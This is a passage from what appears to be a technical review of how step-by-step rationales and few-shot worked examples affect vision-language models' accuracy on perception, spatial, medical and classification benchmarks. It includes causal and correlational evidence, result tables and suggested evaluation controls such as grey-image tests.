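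Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement in drawing boxes largely to better-formed replies, since the models made fewer format errors when they wrote a rationale. The gain is therefore poor evidence that the models located objects more accurately, and the pointing scores suggest that they did not. The 4.6-point loss on grounding that Jin and colleagues report is also weak evidence, because their printed prompts for that task require both an option letter and the coordinates of a box. This contradiction may have caused more errors under one instruction than the other. The two papers report opposite effects and each has a format problem, so the effect of a rationale on drawing boxes remains unsettled.

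Open models showed no common pattern. When asked for a step-by-step rationale instead of a direct answer, InternVL3-8B fell from 46.4 to 32.3 at pointing, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.9 to 19.0 at pointing and from 0.7 to 14.5 on boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B can plainly recognise objects, so its near-zero direct scores are a reason to read its replies before interpreting the gains.

Rationales were more useful for tasks with several steps. In one task, the model must choose which coloured arrow a robot's gripper should follow to reach a silver vessel. GPT-4o first located the vessel on the left, then worked out where each arrow pointed, and chose the blue one. With a rationale, its score rose from 36.0% to 46.7% on such questions about movement, and from 44.8% to 50.5% on questions about task planning. The scores of GPT-5 and o3 changed by less than 2 points on both.

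The benchmark also has 35 long episodes, in which a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. With a rationale, GPT-5's success rate fell from 40.0% to 34.3% and o3's rose from 34.3% to 42.9%, but these changes amount to only two episodes lost and three gained.

### Predicting the sign of the effect

These results support a rule of thumb. Imagine that someone has already written down everything in the image that bears on the question, and ask what work remains:

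- If several steps of calculation or deduction remain, or a comparison of several images, expect a rationale to help.
- If nothing remains, because the answer is itself something to see or recognise, expect no gain and quite possibly a loss of a few points.
- If the hard part is working out the image itself, as in a visual puzzle, expect a large model to gain and a small one to lose.

When a model reads an invoice, a direct answer suits finding the total printed at the bottom, while checking that the items add up to that total calls for a rationale. This rule predicts only whether a rationale helps or hurts, not by how much. Measured gains range from about 3 points for science in Jin and colleagues' average to more than 14 points for GPT-4o in engineering.

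The rule fails most often with weaker models, which may lose accuracy on reasoning questions too, as Qwen2-VL-7B did. It also fails when an instruction changes the form of the answer as well as the reasoning, which is the most likely explanation for the gains in drawing boxes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet pointed slightly more accurately with a rationale, an exception with no obvious cause.

A rationale can also help on what looks like a purely visual test when it includes relevant knowledge. Jin and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a chessboard partly in shadow and asked whether two of its tiles were the same colour. In its rationale, the model first noted that one tile looked much darker, then identified the picture as a famous optical illusion in which the two tiles are the same shade of grey. It correctly answered yes.

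Finally, when a model reasons before answering under either instruction, there is little difference for the rule to predict. This may be why GPT-5's and o3's scores for pointing and drawing boxes did not change by much more than a point.

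## Why a written rationale can lose what the image shows

A model that writes a rationale describes the image before answering, and any error in the description can carry over into the answer. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B miscounted the vehicles in an image because it had left two off its list.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the lost accuracy. The model may misread the image in an early sentence and build on the error. Its attention may move from the image to its own text as the rationale grows. It may settle on an answer before it starts writing, so that the rationale adds nothing. Or it may describe what the question makes likely instead of what the image shows. Some of the evidence is causal and comes from experiments in which researchers changed the image or the text and measured how the answers changed. The rest only shows which model behaviors are correlated with errors.

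### The loss on spatial questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, eight general and nine reasoning, on 13 benchmarks with questions about relative position, depth, size, viewpoint and motion. The plain prompt gave the question and options and asked for the letter and text of the correct option. The rationale prompt also told the model to write out its thinking first. Replies could run to 32,768 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two prompts' results.

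The table gives average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks for some of the general models and for four more GPT models that the team tested separately.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rationale prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5% | 56.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 59.7% | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1% | 64.5% | −2.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4% | 61.9% | −4.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4% | 62.3% | −3.1 |
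| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 65.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4% | 67.8% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | 60.6% | −1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.8% | 69.9% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% | −0.7 |

Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of about 3%, which matches the five open models in the table. Two other open models, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, lost about a point or less, but their scores were so close to chance (38.8%) that they had little room to fall. The mean loss for all eight general models, including those two and GPT-4o, is 2.1 points.

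The loss was fairly consistent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did worse with a rationale on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. InternVL3.5-38B's loss was larger but is less convincing, because more than half of it comes from two benchmarks. On one of these, MMSIBench, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.7% on the same benchmark with no usable image, so the lower score suggests a problem with the format of InternVL3.5-38B's replies.

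The GPT models' results hardly changed between the two prompts. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that this is because their rationales are short. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters, compared with 3,600 for the open reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But GPT-5-mini also reasons in tokens that OpenAI does not show, so the length of its visible text is a poor measure of how much it reasons. The plain prompt also did not forbid reasoning, so these models may have done much the same thing under both prompts.

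### Misreading the image in words

The best evidence for an early misreading comes from *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 15 open and six closed models on questions with two possible answers, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. To find which answer a model was more likely to give at any point, Zhang added "Answer: (" to the text and compared the probabilities of the two option letters.

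Zhang tested seven open models on 151 photographs with questions about left and right, where mirroring the photograph reverses the correct answer. When the models answered directly, mirroring moved their answers by 69.6 points on average, on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image and 0 means the image has no effect. Zhang then had each model write a rationale for the original photograph, removed the concluding sentence, and mirrored the photograph while keeping the text. Mirroring now moved the answers by only 3.4 points. In 125 cases the rationale had stated a false relation, and the model never used the image to correct it.

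This is causal evidence that the written text largely determines the answer. A consistent reasoner should follow its own reasoning, and the mismatch between text and image was artificial, so the result does not by itself show a fault. The harm comes from false statements in the rationale. Zhang collected 3,014 cases in which a model answered correctly without a rationale and wrongly with one, all on rendered shapes. In 57% of them, the last relation in the rationale was false. In another 24%, it was true, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. The remaining rationales stated no relation.

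Editing the rationale confirmed that it influences the answer. On questions about rendered shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.1% when answering directly and 68.5% with its own rationale. When Zhang replaced the rationale's first claim about the two shapes with the true one and let the model continue, accuracy rose to 98.4%. This is not surprising, because a true claim gives away most of the answer. The more informative result came from replacing the claim with a neutral sentence, which left accuracy at 70.4% because the text that followed introduced new errors at a similar rate.

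The models seem to have the correct visual information even when they write a false claim. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models at the word that states the relation. It recovered the true depth order with 88–93% accuracy, even when the model had just written the opposite. At least part of the loss therefore happens when the model puts the image into words.

Jin and colleagues report correlational evidence that supports this. They had OpenAI's o4-mini split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions. Some were about the figure, and others covered steps that don't need it, such as solving an equation already read off it. Models scored about 20% lower on the visual questions, and accuracy on the full problems correlated more strongly with accuracy on these than on the non-visual ones. In logic puzzles, more than 80% of errors came from faulty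 reasoning about the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes how such an error spreads in physics and geometry problems. The model misidentifies part of a diagram, bases its explanation on that mistake and then calculates a wrong value.

The losses are not always large, however. On 767 questions from established benchmarks of natural images, the accuracy of Zhang's seven main models changed by no more than about 3 points, and no change was statistically clear. On a hard set of overlapping shapes, the leading closed models did about as well with a rationale as without one: Claude Opus 5.5 went from 85.2% to 84.7%, GPT-6 Astra from 91.3% to 93.2% and Gemini 4 Argon from 96.7% to 96.9%. When Zhang kept a correct rationale but swapped the image it described, these three models usually followed the new image. Three other closed models, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed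 the text, as the open models did. Reasoning while answering may explain the difference, but the six closed models also differ in many other ways.

### Supplying the visual facts in medicine

If misreading the image causes the loss, helping models read it should reduce the loss. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, tested this on medical images, where the relevant detail may be a faint lesion. They ran seven models on five benchmarks with both a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 76.4% to 62.1% for Hulu-Med-7B, a specialised medical model.

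The researchers then gave four models two kinds of help on SLAKE, the only one of the benchmarks that marks the relevant region of each image. One was the coordinates of a box around that region, and the other was an expert-level model's description of the image. The table shows accuracy without help and with both kinds combined.

| Model | Direct, no help | Rationale, no help | Direct, both | Rationale, both |
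|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The help closed the gap for three models and narrowed it from 24.1 points to 10.7 for Hulu-Med. The box alone raised InternVL3's accuracy by 7.0 points with a rationale and by 4.3 points when it answered directly. Incorrect boxes and descriptions lowered accuracy with a rationale.

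These results are causal, but they do not fully isolate perception. If a good description contains the answer, a model could copy it under either prompt, and the two scores would converge for that reason alone. The boxes are better evidence because they show only where to look. The rationales still gained more than the direct answers, which fits the idea that misreading the image had hurt them more.

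### Attention moving from image to text

For each token it writes, a model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, including the tokens that represent the image. Jin and colleagues plotted these weights for the reasoning model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and found that attention shifted from the image to the reasoning text as the rationale got longer.

GPT-4.1 also marked two kinds of rechecking in rationales divided into ten parts of equal length. Remarks that questioned the reasoning became more frequent until about the middle and then declined. Remarks such as "Let me double-check the image" declined steadily from the start. Both measurements are correlational, and a model might look at the image less either because it has stopped checking or because it has already written down what it needs.

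Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* by blocking attention to the image partway through a reply. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and one task was to count objects of a given colour. Direct answers lost no accuracy when the block began after the model had read the question. Answers with a rationale did lose accuracy, but they lost less when the block began later. On a follow-up question about one part of the picture, blocking reduced accuracy if it began before the model had written the colours it needed, but had no measurable effect if it began afterwards.

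Less attention to the image is therefore not necessarily harmful. Once the needed facts are in the text, the model can work from them, and its answer depends on whether they are correct. Zhang's controls support this for rationales of up to 512 tokens. Showing six open models the image again after the rationale recovered at most 0.8 points. Replacing the rationale with a separate turn of neutral text of the same length kept accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering, so neither length nor distance from the image explains the loss. Much longer rationales might behave differently.

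### Settling on an answer before the rationale

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues argue in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) that models often choose an answer early and write a rationale to fit it. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, asking for a rationale lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 83.4% to 79.2%. Its score also fell by 3.8 points on CV-Bench, which tests visual skills such as spatial relations, and by 0.5 points on CLEVR, which shows rendered objects. However, the Qwen models could write only 256 tokens when asked for a rationale, so some chart answers may have been cut off.

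To detect early commitment, the researchers stopped the rationale after each token, added "Therefore the answer is" and measured the probability of the correct answer. Let *P*_t(correct) be that probability after *t* tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and *P*_t(pad) the probability of a meaningless padding token. For a rationale of *T* tokens, the commitment score is

(1/*T*) × Σ [log *P*_t(correct) − log *P*_t(pad)], summed from *t* = 0 to *T*.

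A high score means that the model favoured the correct answer early on. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.94 and the 7B version scored 0.77. A second measure compared the probability of the correct answer when the model saw the real image and when it saw a blank one. The image made almost no difference for the 3B model (0.06) but a large difference for the 7B model (0.97).

These measurements are a weak explanation for the loss. Early confidence in the correct answer may make a rationale redundant, but it doesn't explain why the final answer would be wrong. Commitment also didn't track accuracy closely. The two Qwen models scored within a point of each other with a rationale, and the one that relied heavily on the image still lost 4.2 points. Zhang's results suggest nearly the reverse of early commitment for many lost answers. In these cases, the probability of the correct option averaged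 0.73 shortly before one sentence, usually a false spatial claim, brought it below one half.

Sinha and colleagues also changed how they trained six models, penalising a high probability for the answer early in the rationale and rewarding attention to the image. On CLEVR, five of the six then did better with a rationale than without. On ChartQA, all six still did better without one, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap was 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 after ordinary training. When they tested each part separately on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with CLEVR, the penalty added 0.5 points and the attention reward added 1.4. These results show that the training can help, but not that early commitment to an answer or low attention to the image caused the original errors.

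### Filling in what the question makes likely

You can often guess a good deal about an image from the question asked about it. Someone who asks where a cave is in relation to the trees has probably seen a picture with a cave below some trees. Kancheti and colleagues tested how much models rely on such guesses by replacing every image with a plain grey one of the same size.

With the original options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6% when asked plainly and 37.5% when asked for a rationale. Both scores are close to chance, so asking for a rationale did not improve its guesses. With the option "Cannot determine from the image" added and counted as correct, the same model scored 76.4% when asked plainly but 43.4% when asked for a rationale.

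In the cave example, ViGoRL-7B, a reasoning model trained from the same backbone, wrote that the entrance appeared at the bottom of the image, gave coordinates for it and answered "below". The eight reasoning models built on this backbone chose "cannot determine" between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time.

The experiment is causal, since for the backbone only the instruction changed. But some of the 33-point difference may come from the prompts and the scoring:

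- The prompt for one of the benchmarks, OmniSpatial, told models never to reply that they had insufficient information.
- ViGoRL's own prompt told it to pick the most relevant option when the answer was unclear.
- The text model that matched replies to options had an instruction to give no credit for "Cannot determine" or similar wording. A reply with the option's letter could still score, but one with only its text might not, and the two instructions may have produced different shares of each.

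The grey image also tests a model when there is nothing to see, and the model may behave differently with a real photograph. Jin and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by covering only the critical part of an image with a mosaic. The output of reasoning models then expressed doubt about both the image and the reasoning more often, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

When Wu and colleagues blurred a medical image, removed it or replaced it with a black one, accuracy fell further with a rationale than without. This seems at first to contradict the grey-image result, because removing the image should matter less if rationales simply make models ignore it. When answering directly, a model may fall back on useful expectations, such as the most common finding for a type of scan, whereas writing a rationale may lead it to invent a description and follow it. That would also explain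 why the backbone stopped choosing "cannot determine".

Current models can still report what is likely to be in an image instead of what is there. *HumanSightBench* (2026) analyzes errors by leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, and describes cases in which a model detected a misspelled word in an image but reported the corrected spelling. The analysis does not establish how common this is, or whether extra reasoning causes it.

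### Running a no-image control

An evaluator can repeat the grey-image test on almost any benchmark. The basic control runs both instructions on the original images and on grey ones, with the same options and scoring. The gain from the image under instruction *p* is

*G*(*p*) = *A*(*p*, image) − *A*(*p*, grey),

where *A* is accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment, the gain was 62.7 − 38.6 = 24.1 points when asked plainly and 59.7 − 37.5 = 22.2 with a rationale. The rationale therefore cost 3.0 points with the image and 1.1 without it. Only the remaining 1.9 points reflect a difference in what the model got from the image.

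The control also identifies questions that do not need their images. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on the benchmarks tested. The ratio should be compared with what guessing would produce, though. On the 13 spatial benchmarks, where chance is 38.8%, a model that scores 62.7% with images would keep 62% of its accuracy by guessing. The accuracy gained from the image also varies by subject, from 1 to 77 points across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026).

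To test for invented details, the evaluator adds a lettered "cannot determine" option, removes any instruction that forbids declining, and checks by hand that the readout accepts the option. The option should also appear with the original images, because a model that picks it for every grey image but also for a third of the clear photographs is overcautious rather than good at noticing missing evidence.

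### Asking for the visual facts separately

A no-image control can't show whether a wrong answer came from reading the image or from reasoning about it. For that, the evaluator can take a sample of questions, write down the visual facts that each one needs, and run three tests:

1. Show the image and ask only for the facts, such as the number of vehicles or which shape covers the other.
2. Give the correct facts as text and ask for the inference.
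3. Ask the full question with a rationale, and check the facts stated in it.

If the model fails the first test, it has trouble reading the image even without a long rationale. If it passes the first but states false facts in the third, writing the rationale is introducing the errors. If it fails the second, better vision would not be enough. The facts supplied in the second test must not contain the answer, because the model could then pass by copying it.

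Zhang uses a simple sum to divide the effect of a rationale in this way. Let *D* be the accuracy of direct answers and *W* the share of rationales whose last stated relation is correct. Then

effect of the rationale = (*W* − *D*) + *A*,

where *A* is the change at the final step, from the written relation to the answer. On one set of overlapping shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B had *D* = 83.0% and *W* = 61.5%, so writing cost it 21.5 points, while the final step gained 0.7. On another set, the open model Molmo-7B-D had *D* = 88.1% and *W* = 93.0%. Its written relations were more accurate than its direct answers, but it lost 17.4 points at the final step.

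Molmo mostly failed on questions that reversed the wording of its rationale. Given an edited rationale that correctly placed F in front of K, it correctly answered 99.0% of questions that repeated this relation, but only 17.1% of those that asked whether K was behind F. *MM-OPD* (2026) describes a related failure where a model writes down the right visual fact and then reasons from a distracting one. A sharper image would not fix either problem. For Molmo, an evaluator could reword the question to match the stated relation and check whether accuracy recovers.

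## Putting worked examples in the prompt

The prompts compared so far contained no solved examples. Adding some has raised some scores by more than 50 points and lowered others by just as much, although the examples give the model more correct information. Even a large gain may have little to do with the ability being tested.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used pictures such as a peacock edited to have three legs. Asked how many legs it has, a model often answers 2, the usual number for a bird. The prompt could first show a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct number in curly brackets. The model could pick up any of four things from these examples:

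- the answer format, here a number in curly brackets;
- the range of possible answers, which evidently includes odd numbers;
- the task rule, which is to count the visible legs rather than recall how many the species has;
- visual evidence, meaning what the example images show and how it corresponds to their answers.

A model that gains only from the format has not become any better at counting legs.

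### Building the prompt

Examples should come from a training or development split, so that no test question appears in the prompt with its answer. MMMU reserves five questions per subject for this purpose. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took their examples from each dataset's training split.

Test material can still leak into the prompt. Some datasets have several questions about each picture, so a search for similar examples may return the test image itself along with facts about it.

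A subtler problem arises when examples and test images come from the same small pool. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, drew both from the test split of each dataset. No answers carry over from one question to the next, but one dataset shows ten industrial products from many angles, so an example and a test image may show the same object. Matching two views of one object is easier than recognising a new member of a category.

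The best number of examples depends on the model. In the leg-counting study, which also had tasks on colour, shape, direction and position, the larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples, while Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 got worse beyond roughly 8 to 16. An evaluator can try 1, 4 and 16 examples on development questions, then run the test once with the best number. Huang and colleagues instead compared the best of four few-shot scores with a single zero-shot score, which gives few-shot prompting a small advantage.

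The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues tested ten different sets of 16 examples, each balanced as evenly as possible across the answers so that a model couldn't gain by repeating the most common one. On leg counting, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 53.7% with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so an evaluator with only one set could easily have reported 40% or 68%.

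Examples with images require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues note that 16 or 32 examples can push a prompt above 100,000 tokens. On a benchmark of 900 questions with one image each, adding 16 examples per question raises the number of images to 15,300. If every question uses the same examples, software can process them once and store the result, but this doesn't help when each question has its own examples.

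When researchers choose separate examples for each test question, they usually pick similar ones. An encoder turns every image and question into a list of numbers, and a program picks the examples whose numbers are closest to those of the test question. Huang and colleagues found that similar examples worked better than random ones for Llama-3.2-11B on three datasets. Random examples worked better for LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model trained from Llama-3.2-11B.

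When a worked example resembles the test question, the two may often have similar answers, so a model can copy the example's answer. A useful check is to score a program that always gives the answer of the most similar example. If it does nearly as well as the model, the few-shot score is poor evidence that the model is doing more than copying.

The order of the examples also matters. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) put the most similar example last because earlier work had found that models tended to repeat the answers of the latest examples, even when earlier ones were more relevant. This may raise the score, but it also makes copying more likely, so random orders are better for measuring what a model has learned. They also cite a finding that the order of image and text within each example affects scores more than the order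 of the examples.

Finally, if the model is to write a rationale, the examples need rationales too. Huang and colleagues had each reasoning model write the rationales for its examples, which saves manual work and gives them the model's usual style. LLaVA-CoT scored 56.3% with no examples. With eight examples from M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images, it scored 42.3% when they showed only answers and 51.0% when they included rationales. Adding rationales recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the model still did better in this test without examples.

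### Isolating what the examples convey

Each of the four things has a control that changes it while keeping most of the prompt the same.

| What the examples may convey | Control | Result if this explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Describe the format in the zero-shot prompt and accept correct answers in other forms | The advantage over zero-shot disappears |
| Range of answers | Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that many are wrong | The gain survives |
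| Task rule | Use correct examples from another dataset with the same rule | Most of the gain survives |
| Visual evidence | Replace the example images with blank or unrelated ones | The gain disappears |

These controls are imperfect. Wrong answers can mislead a model as well as withhold information, and a blank image is an odd match for a question about a dog. Leaving the images out can be a worse control. When dos Santos and colleagues tested image captioning, most models did about as well with blacked-out example images as with real ones. But the base version of Idefics2, an open model, did much worse when the images were missing, probably because its training had always paired images with text. An evaluator who had only tried leaving the images out might have concluded that the model relied heavily on the content of the example images.

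Despite this complication, *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) reports a clear result from removing the images. To test whether models can learn a new task rather than recognise a familiar one, Chen, Liu and colleagues built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks whose rules appear only in the examples. In one task, the answer is the product of the two numbers a clock's hands point to, but the question never mentions multiplication. The table shows Qwen2-VL's accuracy on TrueMICL and on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs.

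| Test | No examples | Four examples, text only | Four examples with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueMICL, average | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Inferring an arithmetic operation | 13.7% | 18.7% | 67.3% |
| Clock multiplication | 24.0% | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Sudoku | 88.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| VQAv2 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% |

The contribution of the example images is

*V* = *A*(examples with images) − *A*(same examples without images).

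On TrueMICL, *V* is 77.7 − 41.0 = 36.7 points, out of a total gain of 41.3. On VQAv2, it is 0.4 points. Adding four examples to a VQAv2 prompt therefore tests almost nothing beyond what a zero-shot prompt tests, because the question and its own image are enough to answer it.

Results vary more between tasks than the average suggests. Sudoku hardly needs examples, presumably because the model learned the rules in training. Clock multiplication does need them, but Qwen2-VL gained little from them, so it either failed to infer the rule or misread the clocks. Asking it only where the hands point, in a zero-shot prompt, would help to tell which.

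### Early trials

Multimodal models from 2023 seldom benefited from examples on the main benchmarks. MMBench kept zero-shot prompting as its default after an unsuccessful trial with examples. An appendix to MMMU reports tests in which two open models were given up to five solved questions. OpenFlamingo, an open counterpart of DeepMind's Flamingo, stayed at about 26%, roughly what it would get by always choosing the most frequent option. Otter did worse with examples than without.

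In a 2024 comparison of zero-shot, few-shot and rationale prompts, examples similar to the test question raised the accuracy of OpenFlamingo's 3-billion-parameter version from 54.5% to 67.9% on one task. The choice of examples can therefore matter, but it is unclear from this result whether the model learned the task from the examples or copied answers from them.

Differences in training explain some of these early results. Dos Santos and colleagues tested seven models with up to 9 billion parameters on captioning. Models trained on documents that mix several images with text generally improved or held steady with more examples. Those trained on single images with captions got worse, and LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more examples. A model trained on single images may fail a few-shot test because it can't handle several images in one prompt, whatever the questions are about.

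Training a model to follow instructions can also reduce its use of examples. Dos Santos and colleagues compared Idefics2 before and after this training, using CIDEr-D, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The trained version scored much higher with no examples, but with many examples it levelled off about 20 points below the base version. Idefics2 was the only model in the study that allowed this comparison, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The result is consistent with the shift to zero-shot testing that came with instruction-following models.

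### Copying and formatting

If examples teach a model how to do a task, examples from a different dataset for the same task should also help. Huang and colleagues tested this with two sets of questions about photographs: TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image, and OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the dataset being tested, but examples from the other dataset improved it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it.

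Formatting accounts for part of this. The scoring program required an exact match, and in one case it rejected a correct answer from OpenFlamingo because the answer had two words instead of one. Examples from the same dataset show how long answers should be, while examples from another may mislead the model about length. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which Idefics2 copied an answer from an example. Earlier studies had described a related shortcut, majority voting, in which a model gives the most common answer among the examples.

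They then tried newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on five datasets. In most cases, even the best few-shot score did not beat the zero-shot one. Llama-3.2-11B was an exception on the two datasets scored by matching text, where its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA and from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA. On the three datasets where GPT-4o mini judged the answers, its gains were 0.0, 0.4 and 1.3 points. The datasets differ in subject as well as scoring, but we would expect this pattern if the examples mainly taught the model how to phrase its answers.

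Other results suggest that these models made little use of the content of the examples. Removing examples with incorrect rationales, or basing the rationales on those supplied with the dataset, usually changed scores by only a point or two and did not always improve them. With newer models, examples from another dataset sometimes worked better than examples from the dataset being tested.

Examples can also make a model stop following a format it had been using correctly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 named the colours of drawn shapes with 100% accuracy with no examples. With 16, it averaged 58.2%, with a standard deviation of 45 points across the ten sets of examples. Because scores can only range from 0 to 100, a spread that wide means that some sets left accuracy near 100% and others cut it to near zero. The program counted any reply without curly brackets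 as wrong, so the low scores are more likely to reflect format failures than an inability to name colours. Reading a few of the replies would settle which explanation is right.

### When the image contradicts what the model expects

The edited pictures gave much better evidence that examples can change how a model uses an image. Wang and colleagues tested 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones, which included oddly coloured animals and a diamond-shaped stop sign. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the format, both kinds should have improved by similar amounts, since the questions were identical. Scores on some ordinary pictures were already near perfect, but the contrast also held for leg counting, where scores had plenty of room to improve.

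The controls support this explanation. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on leg counting with different sets of 16 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with their leg counts | 54.4% |
| Same examples, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Drawings of shapes, with the number of shapes | 43.5% |
| Animals, with their colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with their shapes | 25.2% |

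The examples with blank images still showed the format and the range of answers, but accuracy was lower with them than with no examples. Examples of counting shapes produced about half of the full gain, although the drawings contained no animals. That half probably comes from showing that the task is to count what is in the image.

The other half might come from a hint that animals in this test often look wrong, since the standard examples mixed edited and ordinary animals. But the animal-colour examples should have given a similar hint, and they added only 2.5 points. The model may have needed examples with unusual numbers of legs in particular. Running the test with only ordinary animals as examples would help check this.

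On the abstract drawings, 32 examples with shuffled answers cut the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235B) from 81.1% to 57.5%, but that of the smallest (2B) only from 63.7% to 63.4%. The small model's stability is a bad sign because it suggests the model was ignoring the link between each image and its answer.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism and found that, after 16 examples, models paid less attention to the image parts they represented internally as "peacock" and more to those they represented as legs. When the researchers blocked the "peacock" parts in a zero-shot prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of other image parts at random lowered it to 28.2%. This is evidence that recognising the species caused some of the errors.

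However, the examples did not teach the models to count. On drawings with 8 to 16 shapes, where no expectation about animals could interfere, the examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others. Even on leg counting, Qwen3-VL-32B still got almost two thirds of the edited animals wrong with 16 examples, and its accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7 points.

These results partly counter the pessimism of 2025. The datasets that Huang and colleagues used contain mostly ordinary images, for which a model's priors are usually right. Wang and colleagues also found almost no benefit from examples on such images. An evaluator who uses only a standard benchmark could therefore miss the cases where examples help most.

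### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

Image classification shows a similar split. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, each question has five possible categories, and the few-shot prompt contains one labelled image of each. Six of the datasets cover familiar categories such as birds, dogs and aircraft, while the other six cover less familiar ones such as Lego bricks, yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs. The table gives average accuracy, with chance at 20%.

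| Model | Familiar, no examples | Familiar, one per category | Unfamiliar, no examples | Unfamiliar, one per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 90.7% | 72.2% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.2% | 76.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.1% | 84.9% | 57.0% | 76.9% |

All three models got worse on the familiar categories, where the names alone had been enough. On the unfamiliar ones, the two Qwen models gained 17 and 20 points, while InternVL3 lost about one.

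The category names, as well as the example images, may have contributed to these gains. To test this, the researchers replaced every name with a label such as "Class 1". Average accuracy over all 12 datasets fell to 23.4% for InternVL3 and 27.8% for Qwen3-VL, both close to chance, while Qwen2.5-VL reached 51.4%. Without names, a model can only compare the test image with the examples, which InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL could hardly do with this prompt.

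The same models did far better when the researchers split each question into five comparisons. Each prompt showed the test image and one example and asked whether they belonged to the same category. The program then chose the category for which the model gave "Yes" the highest score. The three models averaged between 79% and 83%, even though the prompts still did not name the categories. The models could compare the images, but the prompt with all five examples did not reveal this ability.

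A few-shot score, like any other, is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. With the single prompt, Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on three of the unfamiliar datasets fell from 73.9% with one example per category to 50.2% with five. With the pairwise method, which also named the kind of category, such as "yoga pose", the extra examples raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.8%. However, this method needs access to the model's token scores and one run for every example.

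SigLIP, a much simpler model that encodes images but cannot converse, scored 72.6% on the unfamiliar datasets by picking the category of the most similar example. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored lower with the ordinary few-shot prompt, even though they were given the category names. A model can therefore score high on few-shot classification by matching images, without understanding what defines a category.

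### Learning a new rule from a manual

Examples are only one way to teach a model something new in the prompt. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from illustrated rules, manuals, videos and labelled pictures. A model might read an assembly manual and then have to work out the next step from a photograph of a half-built object. Each of the 102 tasks has a list of criteria, and a reply passes only if it meets all of them.

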